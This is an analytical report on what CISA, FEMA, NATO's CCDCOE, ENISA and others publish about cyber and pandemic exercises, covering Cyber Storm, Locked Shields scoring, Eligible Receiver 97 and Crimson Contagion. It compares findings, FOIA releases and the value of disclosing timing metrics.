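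The report closes with 39 recommendations, which CISA describes as "offered by participants". None has a deadline, and most are addressed to broad groups such as "cloud customers" or "the federal government", with only three addressed to CISA alone. Although CISA used HSEEP to plan the exercise, the recommendations are not corrective actions in HSEEP's sense. Attributing them to participants also lets CISA pass them on without promising to act on them. But it would be easy to check whether CISA has followed two of the three addressed to it, which are to name a lead for international coordination and to give fusion centres, the state and local offices that share threat information with federal agencies, a larger part in the next Cyber Storm.

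### Finding 5

The finding with the most to offer an outside assessor is the fifth. Its headline is that federal arrangements for coordinating a serious cyber incident "are not well understood". Under a 2016 presidential directive, CISA leads the work of helping victims, the FBI leads the investigation, and a centre under the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The text under the headline follows the federal response through several steps:

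1. CISA brought together a group to score the severity of the simulated attack. The group settled on High, or Orange, but "resource constraints" kept some important agencies from contributing.
2. CISA staff briefed the Cyber Response Group, a committee that the National Security Council runs. The committee thought that an attack of this size should realistically score Severe, or Red.
3. The committee recommended setting up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the body meant to coordinate the federal response. Time ran short, and players never saw it in full operation.

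Players could also report to the FBI and the investigative task force it leads, but CISA wrote that this part of the exercise was less "robust" than it could have been, again because of limited resources.

These details don't quite match the headline. Training and clearer plans can help officials who don't understand the arrangements, but training won't help much if agencies don't have the people to take part. CISA recognised the staffing problem and called the missing agencies a "significant concern" for a real emergency, when staff might be busy elsewhere. Yet none of the five recommendations under the finding mentions staff or money. They call for agencies to review their roles, allow for changes in the national plan and hold more exercises.

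An outside assessor can use the finding to decide what to ask. A congressional committee could ask CISA which agencies gave no score, and ask the FBI whether it had too few people to take part or the organisers had too few to simulate its role. Anyone could request the scoring group's worksheets under FOIA. The participant list also helps, because the missing agencies should be among the 35 federal departments and agencies on it.

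The same assessor could not say whether federal coordination was good enough, because the report contains no times and no target. The process arguably worked if the Cyber Response Group corrected the score within an hour, since a senior committee caught a mistake, but if the correction came on the third day, the government spent most of the exercise underrating the attack. CISA also doesn't explain what agencies would have done differently under Red, so a reader can't judge whether the disagreement mattered.

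One more sentence would have told readers much more. With invented figures, it could have read, "Three of nine agencies gave no score, and the group took 26 hours against a target of 12." Readers could compare that with the next exercise, and it would identify no agency. *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an October 2026 FedScoop commentary by Kathy Hsu, argued for something similar. It called for agencies and infrastructure operators to share exercise criteria so that they can prove they are able to act on threat intelligence together.

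CISA already publishes plainer verdicts from another kind of test. In August 2026 it released the results of simulated attacks by its own specialists on two organisations. The specialists got into both. A water facility quickly isolated them and shut down the attack, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts, as Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*. The comparison is a little unfair to Cyber Storm, because CISA's attackers know when they got in and when they were thrown out, whereas Cyber Storm's players respond to messages about an attack that never happens. Cyber Storm's planners also offered companies a "no-fault" setting and "a voice in the interpretation" of the findings, and fewer companies might take part if they were graded. But publishing a time and a target for the federal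 government's own scoring process would not grade any company.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

CISA's report on Cyber Storm VIII, held in March 2022, has much the same form. It has five findings instead of eight, each with observations and "stakeholder-derived" recommendations, and it too ends with a participant list. CISA again gave no times or pass marks with the findings.

Some complaints also recurred between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 companies noted that the national plan for cyber incidents was older than CISA, and participants wanted a clearer division of work between CISA and the FBI. In September 2024 an updated plan had still not been released for public comment. Participants in 2022 found that the government was slow to declassify useful information, and limits on sharing it still frustrated participants in 2024. The report on the series' first exercise had already found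 that classified information and networks made coordination harder, both among agencies and with industry, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Storm exercise challenged coordination, communications* (2006).

The same complaint recurs in these reports over 18 years, but without measurements, readers can't tell whether the problem has improved. Sharing information might have taken three days in 2006 and three hours in 2024, and participants could have complained both times because three hours was still too slow.

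In Cyber Storm VIII, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group was activated in response to events in the scenario for the first time in the series. Its members held daily calls and briefed the real Cyber Response Group on the last day. In Cyber Storm IX, two years later, the group's activation was "notional", and the report does not mention that the previous exercise had gone further. The reason for the change may be harmless, since the scenario was different and the organisers may have planned their three days differently. But it was a step back in what the government practised, and readers can find it only by comparing the two reports.

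The 2022 report also mentions ICE STORM, a classified exercise that ran alongside Cyber Storm VIII. Intelligence staff wrote reports with an unclassified portion that they could share with players outside the classified exercise, and CISA counted this as a success. CISA disclosed nothing else about how ICE STORM went. So even the open series had a classified part that year, presumably with a write-up that only people with clearances could read.

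As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that Cyber Storm X had taken place, and CISA had released no findings. If CISA takes its usual five months to publish, a report on an autumn exercise would appear in spring 2027. For now, the public has the announcement that HSToday reprinted, in which a state agency representative credits Cyber Storm with improving the agency's security posture "tenfold". The announcement does not include the measure behind that figure.

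### What FEMA has released

The National Level Exercises cover every kind of catastrophe, alternating between attacks and natural disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress updated in July, states that reports on the results "are not publicly available". This is true of the full reports, but FEMA has released shorter documents about at least two of the exercises.

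FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2018 After-Action Findings* (2018) is a set of slides on that year's exercise, which simulated a major hurricane on the mid-Atlantic coast. The slides are on the website of the National Response Team, a group of federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical spills. They contain 30 findings, most of them a single sentence long, and some plainly report failures. Most organisations did not successfully use their backup communications, and some could not account for all their staff. FEMA also reports that two of its own regions tried to get ambulances from the same contract, a mistake that could lead to deaths in a real hurricane but is easy for planners to fix.

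FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2022 After-Action Report Executive Summary* (2023) discloses less about problems. The exercise rehearsed a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Pacific Northwest and involved more than 6,400 people. FEMA described the scenario in detail, including up to 16,000 people unable to escape the tsunami, but phrased all 11 findings as advice. One finding is that plans for a backup system for financial transactions would limit disruption during a power loss. Readers can't tell from this whether anyone in the region had such a plan. The three strengths it lists are mostly praise for the exercise itself, such as the number of partners it brought together.

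Some information is missing from the 2022 summary because the exercise never produced it. Because of the pandemic and wildfires, FEMA replaced a planned four-day exercise with 55 smaller events, nearly all of them discussions. It acknowledged that this limited its evaluators' ability to check a timeline from response to recovery. Other details must be in the full report and in the improvement plan that FEMA was still preparing. The summary's cover is marked "for official use only" even though FEMA put it online. The marking may be left over from the restricted version.

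The table compares the three documents.

| | Cyber Storm IX report | 2018 exercise slides | 2022 exercise summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Organisations named | Not listed | Totals by type of organisation |
| Findings | 8, over about 18 pages | 30, mostly one sentence each | 11, all worded as good practice |
| Problems linked to a named office | Rarely | Sometimes | Never |
| Response times and targets | None | None | None |
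| Recommendations | 39, without deadlines | None | None; improvement plan to follow |

FEMA probably wrote the 2018 slides for partners who already knew what had gone wrong, and the 2022 summary for the public. If so, the difference between them is a fair measure of how much an organiser softens its findings for a general audience, but two documents about different disasters are weak evidence of this.

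### What Congress requires, and who gets the full reports

The main statute for FEMA is a 2006 law that Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina. It requires national exercises at least every two years to test how well all levels of government can prevent terrorist attacks and respond to catastrophes. It also requires FEMA to give after-action reports to the participants, as appropriate, but not to publish them. In 2022 a working group of senior officials from the states, the affected FEMA region and federal agencies reviewed the evaluators' findings as they accumulated. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider "mandating post-activity reporting", which implies that Congress has no standing right to a report on each exercise. It also cites a 2020 audit that found FEMA had no formal way of tracking its lessons.

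Cyber Storm counts as the National Cyber Exercise under a defence act for the 2021 fiscal year, and the 2022 exercise was the first with that status. CISA's openness did not begin with the act, because the Department of Homeland Security was publishing reports 14 years before Congress passed it. CISA's planning sheet for Cyber Storm IX did not mention a longer, restricted version of the public report. Participants presumably also have notes on their own performance.

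What the agencies publish in both series therefore seems to depend largely on custom, so CISA could publish a vaguer report next time and FEMA could publish a fuller one.

### National Level Exercise 2026

The current National Level Exercise, which began in April 2026 and will finish in 2027, is the most relevant to cyber security. In the scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation helps carry out cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and the players deal with the consequences. The objectives include testing the federal government's ability to coordinate during cyber incidents, sharing information and communicating with the public. The participants include Colorado, its FEMA regional office, other federal agencies and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities.

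An earlier National Level Exercise, in 2012, simulated a cyberattack with physical effects on infrastructure. President Obama took part, including by holding a Cabinet meeting, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the 2012 National Level Exercise* (2012). FEMA then wrote a "Quick Look Report" that identified many areas for improvement, according to Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication for emergency managers. The 2020 exercise was also to focus on cyber security, but FEMA cancelled most of it when the pandemic arrived.

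The 2026 exercise therefore covers much of the same ground as Finding 5. It could show whether the agencies that gave no score in 2024 take part this time, and whether the coordination group gets beyond a notional start, but the public may not find out. FEMA published its 2022 summary seven months after the last event, so a similar document on this exercise might not appear until late 2027 or 2028, and judging by past summaries it would contain no times. Outsiders may do better to ask Colorado for its own account of how the exercise went, since its state agencies are subject to a public records law.

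## What does NATO publish about Locked Shields and its other cyber exercises?

Locked Shields produces the figures that GridEx and Cyber Storm lack. The organisers attack every team's copy of the same network, score each team in a dozen categories and add up the points. The public gets a few headline numbers and the names of three leading teams. Outsiders have learned some of the rest from participating countries, which disclose their own results selectively, and from a master's thesis that used the organisers' final report.

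### Who controls the findings

NATO accredits the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), but the centre sits outside NATO's chain of command. Its member countries staff and fund it. It had 39 members in 2024, according to a trip report by NATO C2COE (2024), a sister centre for command and control. Slides by the CCDCOE's Kaur Kasak on the lessons of the 2013 exercise opened with a disclaimer that they did not represent NATO's opinions or policies. The centre also runs Crossed Swords, which trains people in offensive operations. NATO itself runs Cyber Coalition, in which allies practise coordinating and sharing information during an attack. Cyber Coalition has no winner, so ministries have no ranking to announce afterwards.

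NATO has four levels of classification, from NATO RESTRICTED up to COSMIC TOP SECRET. Below them is NATO UNCLASSIFIED, a marking for documents that officials may use in their work but may not publish freely. A recipient who wants to publish classified information or lower its marking needs the originator's consent. The Traffic Light Protocol gives the sender similar control, but national secrecy laws back NATO's rule.

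Suppose a national team reports in a classified exercise that it lost 40 minutes because the only officer who could approve a shutdown was on leave. If the organisers include this in their report, they need that country's permission to publish the passage, and they need the same from every other country whose contributions they want to publish. Leaving all such passages out is much less work than asking 30 governments.

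Locked Shields doesn't seem to fall under the strict form of this rule. In his slides *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (2024), Rain Ottis, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology who has helped to run the whole series, called it unclassified and described academic access as "limited, but possible". The organisers could therefore publish more without declassifying anything. They probably hold back because the participating countries prefer it. Dan Ungureanu, the exercise director, told SecurityWeek that countries often face attacks like the simulated ones, so a team that does badly may reveal a weakness its country has at home.

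### How the organisers score a team

According to Ottis, the defending Blue Teams all start from identical conditions, and the attacking Red Team follows a campaign plan with timed objectives. The Blue Teams' scores are therefore comparable, unlike results from GridEx.

Software checks whether each team's services are still running. Teams lose points when the Red Team steals data or tampers with a system. A User Simulation Team plays the ordinary staff who depend on the network and tests whether the services work as they should. Judges mark the teams' situation reports, dealings with the press, answers to legal questions and forensic work (working out from digital traces what the attackers did). The judges explain their marks so that teams can improve during the exercise.

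Much of the scoring method is public, though teams' scores are harder for outsiders to find. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (2019), a conference paper by CCDCOE researcher Mauno Pihelgas, describes the software that measures whether services are up.

Blue Teams in Locked Shields may not disconnect their systems from the network, because they have to defend them while providing services. The exercise therefore produces no evidence about how well anyone could switch a system off and cope without it, which limits how far its results apply to an AI halt exercise.

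### The scores of four teams

The fullest public account of results is *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a thesis by a student of Ottis. It uses the CCDCOE's Final Exercise Report on Locked Shields 2024, which is apparently not public, as the thesis lists it without a web address. The thesis gives scores for four of the 18 teams, labelled F, H, J and P, and the average for all 18, in a table that combines some of the categories.

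| Points, Locked Shields 2024 | Team F | Team H | Team J | Team P | Average of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to successful attacks | −6,361 | −9,610 | −4,291 | −4,658 | −8,938 |
| Services kept running | 16,368 | 14,908 | 15,634 | 16,463 | 15,420 |
| Systems usable by staff | 9,120 | 8,411 | 9,752 | 10,371 | 8,667 |
| Legal work | 9,511 | 14,505 | 12,158 | 14,478 | 12,226 |
| Forensics | 6,210 | 8,406 | 7,989 | 8,518 | 7,608 |
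| Reports and communication | 19,503 | 18,449 | 21,118 | 18,656 | 19,443 |
| Resets and discretionary points | −350 | 0 | 167 | −775 | −394 |
| Total | 54,003 | 55,069 | 62,527 | 63,053 | 54,246 |

Team H finished about 1,000 points ahead of Team F, although F lost far fewer points to attackers, kept more of its services running and left its systems easier to use. H made up the difference in law and forensics. F would probably be the better choice to protect a power grid, but a published ranking would put H first. The average team gained more points from legal work alone than it lost to all successful attacks. That weighting may be sensible for an exercise that also trains lawyers, but it means a team's rank is only a limited measure of its technical defence.

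The organisers can also award or deduct points at their discretion. They gave team J 167 points and took 425 from team P, and the two teams finished 526 points apart. Tammsoo notes that the marks for reporting and strategic communication are subjective too.

Publishing the figures also lets readers check them. The category averages in the thesis add up to 54,032, which is 214 less than the average total, so one of these figures was probably copied incorrectly.

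The thesis also contains details about delays that the American reports omit. In Team H, sub-team leaders gave members between 5 and 15 minutes to solve a problem before they had to pass it to someone more senior. In Team F, some members hesitated to act and referred decisions upwards, which slowed the response. This resembles the control room with the absent manager, although Tammsoo gives no figure for how long anyone waited. The evidence is also limited, because Tammsoo interviewed only one person from each of these teams, about nine months after the exercise.

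Tammsoo hoped to interview all 18 teams, but people from only five agreed, and the analysis left out one of those teams because its interview was incomplete. A survey that the CCDCOE ran in 2025 on similar questions also got a very low response. E-ISAC has had low response rates with GridEx too, but the Locked Shields scores make it possible to compare the teams that talked with the others. The four teams in the thesis averaged 58,663 points. Multiplying the overall average by 18 and subtracting those four teams' totals leaves an average of about 52,980 for the other 14. Four teams are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and one of them won the exercise, but the gap fits the suspicion that stronger participants are more likely to answer surveys like those for GridEx.

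The letters do little to hide the teams' identities. An interviewee from Team P mentioned that the team had come first, and winning countries usually publicize the result. A reader who looks up the 2024 winner can therefore match it to Team P's full set of scores, including below-average marks for threat intelligence and strategic communication.

### From after-action reports to press releases

The CCDCOE used to publish more. It released after-action reports on Baltic Cyber Shield, the 2010 exercise from which the series grew, and on Locked Shields in 2012 and 2013. *Locked Shields 2013* (Kasak, 2013), a set of slides on the website of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, summarises that year's lessons. According to the slides, about 250 people took part, including ten Blue Teams of ten people, each team with one or two legal advisers. The first objective listed was to test whether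 the defending teams were ready.

The objectives for 2024, as Tammsoo reproduces them, are to train people, learn from both sides' tactics, build trust between countries and improve awareness of what is happening on a network. Testing readiness is no longer listed. GridEx also dropped it from its objectives between 2011 and 2015.

The announcements of results have shrunk too. In 2017 the centre's spokespeople named the top three teams in order and the winners of several categories, according to ERR News' *Czech team wins Locked Shields cyber defense exercise* (2017). The Czech Republic won overall, NATO's own incident response team did best in law, Germany in forensics and the United Kingdom in strategic communication. The closing release for 2025, *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace*, lists three top teams but omits the places of the other 14, all scores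 and any category winners, without explaining why.

| Exercise | Blue Teams | Results made public |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10 | After-action report and slides on lessons |
| 2017 | – | First three in order; winners of several categories |
| 2024 | 18 | Category scores for four unnamed teams, through a thesis |
| 2025 | 17 | Three leading teams, without scores |
| 2026 | 16 | Three leading teams, without scores; other places from participants |

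It is unclear why the longer reports stopped. The exercise's growth may be part of the reason, since a report on ten small teams is easier to write, and to clear with every participant, than one on 41 nations.

Reported participation has hardly changed. The centre reported more than 4,000 people from 41 nations in both 2025 and 2026, while the number of teams fell from 18 in 2024 to 17 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), in which NATO's communications agency describes its own team, gives "nearly 4,000" for the 2026 exercise. These figures are rounded, so a change of a few hundred doesn't show much.

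Ottis's slides for 2024 and the centre's opening release for 2026, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, both give the number of attacks as about 8,000. Neither gives the number that succeeded. The organisers must have a good idea of it, because teams lose points for successful attacks. If they published the share of attacks that succeeded each year, they would expose no country, and outsiders would learn something about whether defenders are keeping up.

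Scores from different years can be compared only if the organisers keep the scoring stable. In 2025 the CCDCOE redesigned it to reward collaboration and resilience, so totals from 2024 and 2025 would not be comparable even if the centre published them all. The centre's release does not explain how it measures collaboration or resilience. Max Smeets, a researcher who has written a case study of Locked Shields, notes that teams in early editions could earn extra points for cooperating, but that the organisers struggled to measure cooperation meaningfully and to fit it into a competition.

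The closest thing to a published finding from 2026 is a CCDCOE representative's remark to the trade magazine Janes. The representative said the most novel lesson was about large language models, which have become a "massive force multiplier" for attackers and defenders alike (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). In 2024, by contrast, Tammsoo's interviewees mentioned a team that used AI to answer support tickets. The change is plausible given how fast the models have improved, but the remark includes no measurement, such as how much sooner teams with AI tools found an intruder.

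### What participants give away

Each country decides what to disclose about its own team, and for 2026 these disclosures have revealed part of the ranking. Kovacs (2026), in *Locked Shields 2026*, listed the three leading teams "in no particular order" as France and Sweden; Latvia and Singapore; and Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. LMT, a Latvian telecoms company with employees on the winning team, then put Latvia and Singapore first and the German-led team second in *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector (2026) puts the Swedish-French team third.

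The Polish-Czech team came fourth, according to CZ Defence's *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields* (2026). In *Locked Shields 2026*, Szöllősy (2026), a Hungarian army lieutenant, reports that Hungary's joint team with South Korea came ninth. Under a headline about a "positive outcome", Spain's Defence Staff (2026) was vaguer, saying that its team finished mid-table.

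So five of the 16 places are public, and none of them is in the bottom seven. The organisers had already named three of those five teams. Only two of the other 13 teams gave an exact place in these accounts, which is too few to show whether countries with poor results stay silent. Countries do sometimes disclose a weak result. The Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator published the lessons of a German-Dutch team that came tenth in 2015, although it also mentioned the team's third place in forensics.

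Even together, the national accounts don't amount to a report on the exercise. Most were written for publicity, and participants most want to protect the tactics that would interest other defenders. In an interview that Robert Allen published on RIPE Labs, a site for network engineers, one player attributed the team's success partly to new tactics but declined to describe them. Observers may not disclose any more than players do. NATO C2COE sent people to the 2024 exercise to observe command and control, but its public trip report has the number of participants, some photographs and a link to the CCDCOE's release, and nothing on how well anyone commanded a team.

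Some lessons reach the people who need them by other routes. Romania played alongside Ukraine and Moldova in 2026, and the lessons were due to enter Romanian training courses for public officials and operators of essential services within weeks, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The courses would help operators such as water companies but would not inform journalists.

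Researchers have learned more, mostly when they were close to the organisers. Magdalena Granåsen and Dennis Andersson studied Baltic Cyber Shield using six kinds of evidence, including service monitoring, intrusion logs, observers' reports and surveys. According to Tammsoo, they concluded that no single measure was enough to judge a team. They could also see that some teams did worse because poor internal communication kept them from reporting incidents in time. Such a study needs access to the logs and players, and the organisers decide who gets it.

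Researchers have also released network traffic recorded at the 2023 Partners' Run, the dress rehearsal for Locked Shields. The University of Tartu (2026) described the Partners' Run as the official preliminary run, with 16 teams drawn from universities, industry and the defence community. The rehearsal traffic is useful to developers of intrusion detection software because it shows what a large attack looks like on a network. Because it does not record national teams in the main event, it is much less sensitive, but it also cannot show how those teams perform.

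### Crossed Swords and AI agents

NATO has a stronger reason to be discreet about Crossed Swords than about Locked Shields, because Crossed Swords trains attackers. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the November 2026 edition brought AI agents and an OpenAI product called Daybreak into the training. Two weeks later, Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators had built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. That exercise was very likely Crossed Swords.

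The techniques the agents used may well deserve secrecy, but figures on how often an operator had to stop an agent, and how long the agent took to stop, would reveal little about NATO's methods to an enemy. They would also be useful to anyone planning a similar exercise elsewhere.

### Cyber Europe

The European Union's exercises show that an organiser can publish more with a similar number of governments involved. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) runs Cyber Europe, normally every two years, and each edition covers a different sector. The 2026 exercise took place on 10 and 11 June and covered railways, ports and shipping, according to Latvia's Ministry of Defence (2026). ENISA publishes after-action reports on the series, including reports on the 2018 exercise, which simulated attacks on aviation, and the 2022 exercise, which covered health care.

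ENISA's reports on Cyber Europe are closer to CISA's reports on Cyber Storm than to anything the CCDCOE now issues. Cyber Europe is not a contest, so ENISA has no ranking to withhold, and it can describe problems that several countries share without identifying the ones that struggled most. An outside assessor couldn't use such a report to compare Latvia's defences with Spain's, but a port operator could use it to check its own plans, which it couldn't do with just the names of three winning teams.

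## What have leaks, records requests and declassified files revealed?

Outsiders eventually learned more about four large exercises than officials had first told them. Most of the new material concerned organisation, such as who was in charge, who had the money and which supplies would run out. Hardly any of it would have helped an attacker. The clearest exception is a 1997 list of security holes in US military networks, which the files described below mention but do not reproduce.

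Two of the four were American cyber exercises. The other two, one American and one British, rehearsed influenza pandemics.

| Exercise | Held | First public account | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | June 1997 | Press reports and a Pentagon briefing, April 1998 | Files released piecemeal, mostly between 2015 and 2021 |
| Cyber Storm I | February 2006 | Public report, September 2006 | 328 pages, mostly censored, January 2008 |
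| Exercise Cygnus | October 2016 | An official's remarks, December 2016 | Leaked May 2020, published October 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion | August 2019 | Leaked draft, March 2020 | Complete final report, September 2020 |

### Eligible Receiver 97

In an exercise in June 1997, a team of about 30 people from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, attacked the US military's computer networks. Most of those who had to respond had no warning. The attackers played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies towards those countries.

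The public heard about the exercise ten months later. Government Executive's *Demo shows hackers could cripple military networks* (1998), summarising a Washington Times story, reported NSA officials as saying the exercise had proved that hackers could shut down the American power grid within days. At a Pentagon briefing, spokesman Kenneth Bacon then confirmed that the team had attacked only unclassified systems and had found "a lot of work to do" (*DoD News Briefing*, 1998). He declined to make "apocalyptic statements" about the grid but agreed that hackers could affect it dramatically. That June, the NSA's director told a Senate committee that fewer than thirty people with a nominal budget could do considerable damage to poorly protected systems (Minihan, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, 1998).

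The Pentagon published no evidence for any of this, and some readers did not accept its account. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical 1998 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, criticised a part of the scenario in which the attackers emailed people that the 911 emergency line had failed, expecting everyone to panic and overload it by calling. The essay pointed out that many people who relied on 911 had no internet access and that many who did would suspect a hoax. It also noted that some of the loudest warnings about cyber attacks came from people who sold security services.

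Files released since then support each side on one point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a set of slides that must date from after March 1998 because they mention an arrest that month, divides the attack into two phases. In one, the team only simulated an attack on power and telephone systems, working from "assessed vulnerabilities". In the other, it attacked the military networks for real, and got into many computers, changed and removed data, and interrupted email. The exercise therefore proved that a small team could disrupt the Pentagon, but it did not support the first headlines' claim that an attacker could black out the country. The files still don't include the assessment behind the grid scenario, so the essay's main complaint stands.

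The slides also list failures in the response. Decision-making in Washington was too slow to keep up with the attacks, and there was no structure for coordinating the defence of the Pentagon's networks. Defenders had little ability to detect an attack and great difficulty working out who was behind it.

The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, filed several requests for these files and received only heavily redacted slides. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports that a request by Michael Sare, a retired navy captain who had led the NSA's attacking team, freed eight documents, which the Archive later found in the Pentagon's online reading room. They revealed a third phase of the exercise that earlier histories had missed, which included a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite-tracking sites in Guam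 and Hawaii. Martelle describes role-players seizing a ship at sea but also calls the events in the relevant slides entirely fictional, so it is unclear whether anyone boarded a ship.

The remaining redactions are of two kinds. On the briefing slides, the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, officials withheld the key observations under FOIA's exemption 1, which covers classified information. In the observers' notes, Byron's *Observation Report*, they left readable a Marine general's observation that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, and therefore to decide whether the police or the military should act. They blacked out the general's discussion, lesson and recommended action under exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation. The Pentagon was therefore protecting those passages as advice, and did not claim that an enemy could use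 them.

In 2016 Congress narrowed that exemption, so agencies can no longer use the privilege for deliberations to withhold a record that was at least 25 years old when someone requested it. If someone requested the general's lessons today, the Pentagon would need a different reason to withhold them.

One of the general's reports became public in full, and it criticises the exercise. The Joint Staff's policy planners had no role in the scenario, only four of them took much part, and colleagues dismissed their attempt to explain the wider implications as irrelevant. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) presented the exercise's final observation report, which revealed that the Pentagon had been cutting its technical staff while the networks they had to defend were growing.

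Publishing the NSA's list of specific holes in 1997 would certainly have helped an enemy. When the Pentagon prepared its briefing slides, the NSA had given only 80 percent of the list to the agency that ran the networks, and it expected to finish around 1 August. Full repairs took months, according to *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015), so an attacker with the list could have used it all summer. An enemy might have gained a little from the organisational finding that nobody was in charge, but Minihan told the Senate in open session that the country had deficiencies in its response and little ability to see an attack coming. The attackers' methods weren't secret either, because they used ordinary hacker tools.

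The findings were secret, but the slides record briefings for military commanders on 25 June and for a presidential commission on infrastructure the next day. In February 1998 intruders used a well-known operating system flaw to break into a large number of defence computers. The Pentagon at first feared a link to military operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California. According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, the episode "confirmed" the findings of Eligible Receiver, including the lack of an effective warning system and the unresolved legal questions. The Pentagon did not set up its first joint command for network defence until that December, 18 months after the exercise.

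An unnamed Pentagon official offered a reason for the delay in a book quoted in RCR Wireless News' *Pentagon May Want 3G Spectrum for Protection*. So few people knew the details that the official could not tell whether anyone was acting on the warning. This is a plausible explanation for the people who ran individual networks, but it doesn't explain why the senior officials who knew the details took so long. Sobczak's interviewees thought those officials had moved on to other priorities, and publicity might or might not have kept them interested.

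### The censored Cyber Storm files

The public learned more about how players performed in the first Cyber Storm from the government's own report than from a records request.

The Associated Press' *Trains, Bloggers Are Threats in U.S. Drill* (2008) drew on 328 pages of internal files, which the news agency received nearly two years after requesting them. The Department of Homeland Security had censored most of the contents, but the files still showed much of the scenario, in which Washington's Metro stopped running, people on "No Fly" lists arrived at airports and bloggers revealed where trains were carrying hazardous materials. They also showed that someone had attacked the computers used to run the exercise. The organisers traced the attack to overzealous players and sent everyone an urgent email telling them to stop.

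The agency reported that important players hadn't understood the role of the National Cyber Response Coordination Group, the federal body then responsible for handling major attacks, and that the group had too few technical experts. Sixteen months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) had said that government and industry needed to understand the group better, and had admitted the shortage of experts. It added that another federal team, US-CERT, had to fill the gap, which made it harder for US-CERT to do its own job of passing on information during the worst of the attacks.

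The scenario wasn't much of a secret. Participants had told Bridis, the same Associated Press reporter, about the bloggers in the week of the exercise. Four months later the Department of Homeland Security gave a presentation to security professionals in New York. Its slides, *National Cyber Exercise* (2006), are marked "For Official Use Only" and include a day-by-day timeline with the stopped trains and the "No Fly" list, as well as the names of the villains, among them a fictional Worldwide Anti-Globalization Alliance. An enemy could hardly have gained anything from reading in 2008 what outsiders had seen in 2006. The blacked-out passages may have contained something more dangerous, but nobody without access can tell.

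The slides show that the organisers captured more than 21,000 emails between players and kept a database of observations. Emails carry times, so the department could probably have calculated how long a warning took to travel from a power company to a federal agency and back. The eight published findings describe coordination in words and don't give this time. Unlike in GridEx, the raw evidence for such a figure existed. A narrower request for those emails, or for a summary of their timings, might have taught the public more than the 328 pages about the plot did.

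The department said in 2006 that it was moving rapidly to turn the lessons into solutions. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the eight lessons in 2008.

### Crimson Contagion and the pandemic that followed

Cyber exercises are seldom followed by real events that show whether their findings were right. Eligible Receiver was, in a small way, but no attack has yet blacked out North America as in the GridEx scenarios, so nobody can check GridEx's findings against events. Pandemic exercises allow a better test, because two governments rehearsed a severe pandemic, recorded what would fail and withheld the results before a real one arrived.

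Both exercises assumed influenza, and Covid-19 is caused by a different kind of virus, so their findings about stockpiled flu vaccine had little bearing on it. Newspapers also sought out these two reports because the disaster had happened, and had no reason to look for reports whose warnings came to nothing. The cases can therefore show that withheld findings were sometimes right and important, but not how often.

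The Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu spread around the world. The department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October and marked "For Official Use Only". The public learned of the findings when the New York Times obtained the draft in March 2020. Its reporter David Sanger then described it on NPR, where the presenter said the simulation had shown that the country was underfunded, underprepared and disorganised.

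The final version is the Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). Its first pages contain most of what a legislator would have needed:

- The department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to give tasks to other federal departments.
- It would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as a new strain appeared, because disaster funds probably wouldn't cover a pandemic.
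- The country couldn't make enough vaccines, protective equipment, syringes or N95 masks, or enough of the raw materials for them. It would not be able to import them either, because every other country would want them too.
- States didn't know how to ask Washington for supplies, and questioned why it had turned some of their requests down.

These findings are more specific than most in the public cyber reports, and the writers sometimes showed how strong the evidence was. In a footnote that apparently belongs to a finding about vaccine and stockpile distribution, the department said that three of the 12 states had raised the problem during the exercise and that nearly all 12 confirmed it at the after-action meeting. In this case the meeting improved a finding, although earlier sections gave reasons to fear that the participants' review would soften findings.

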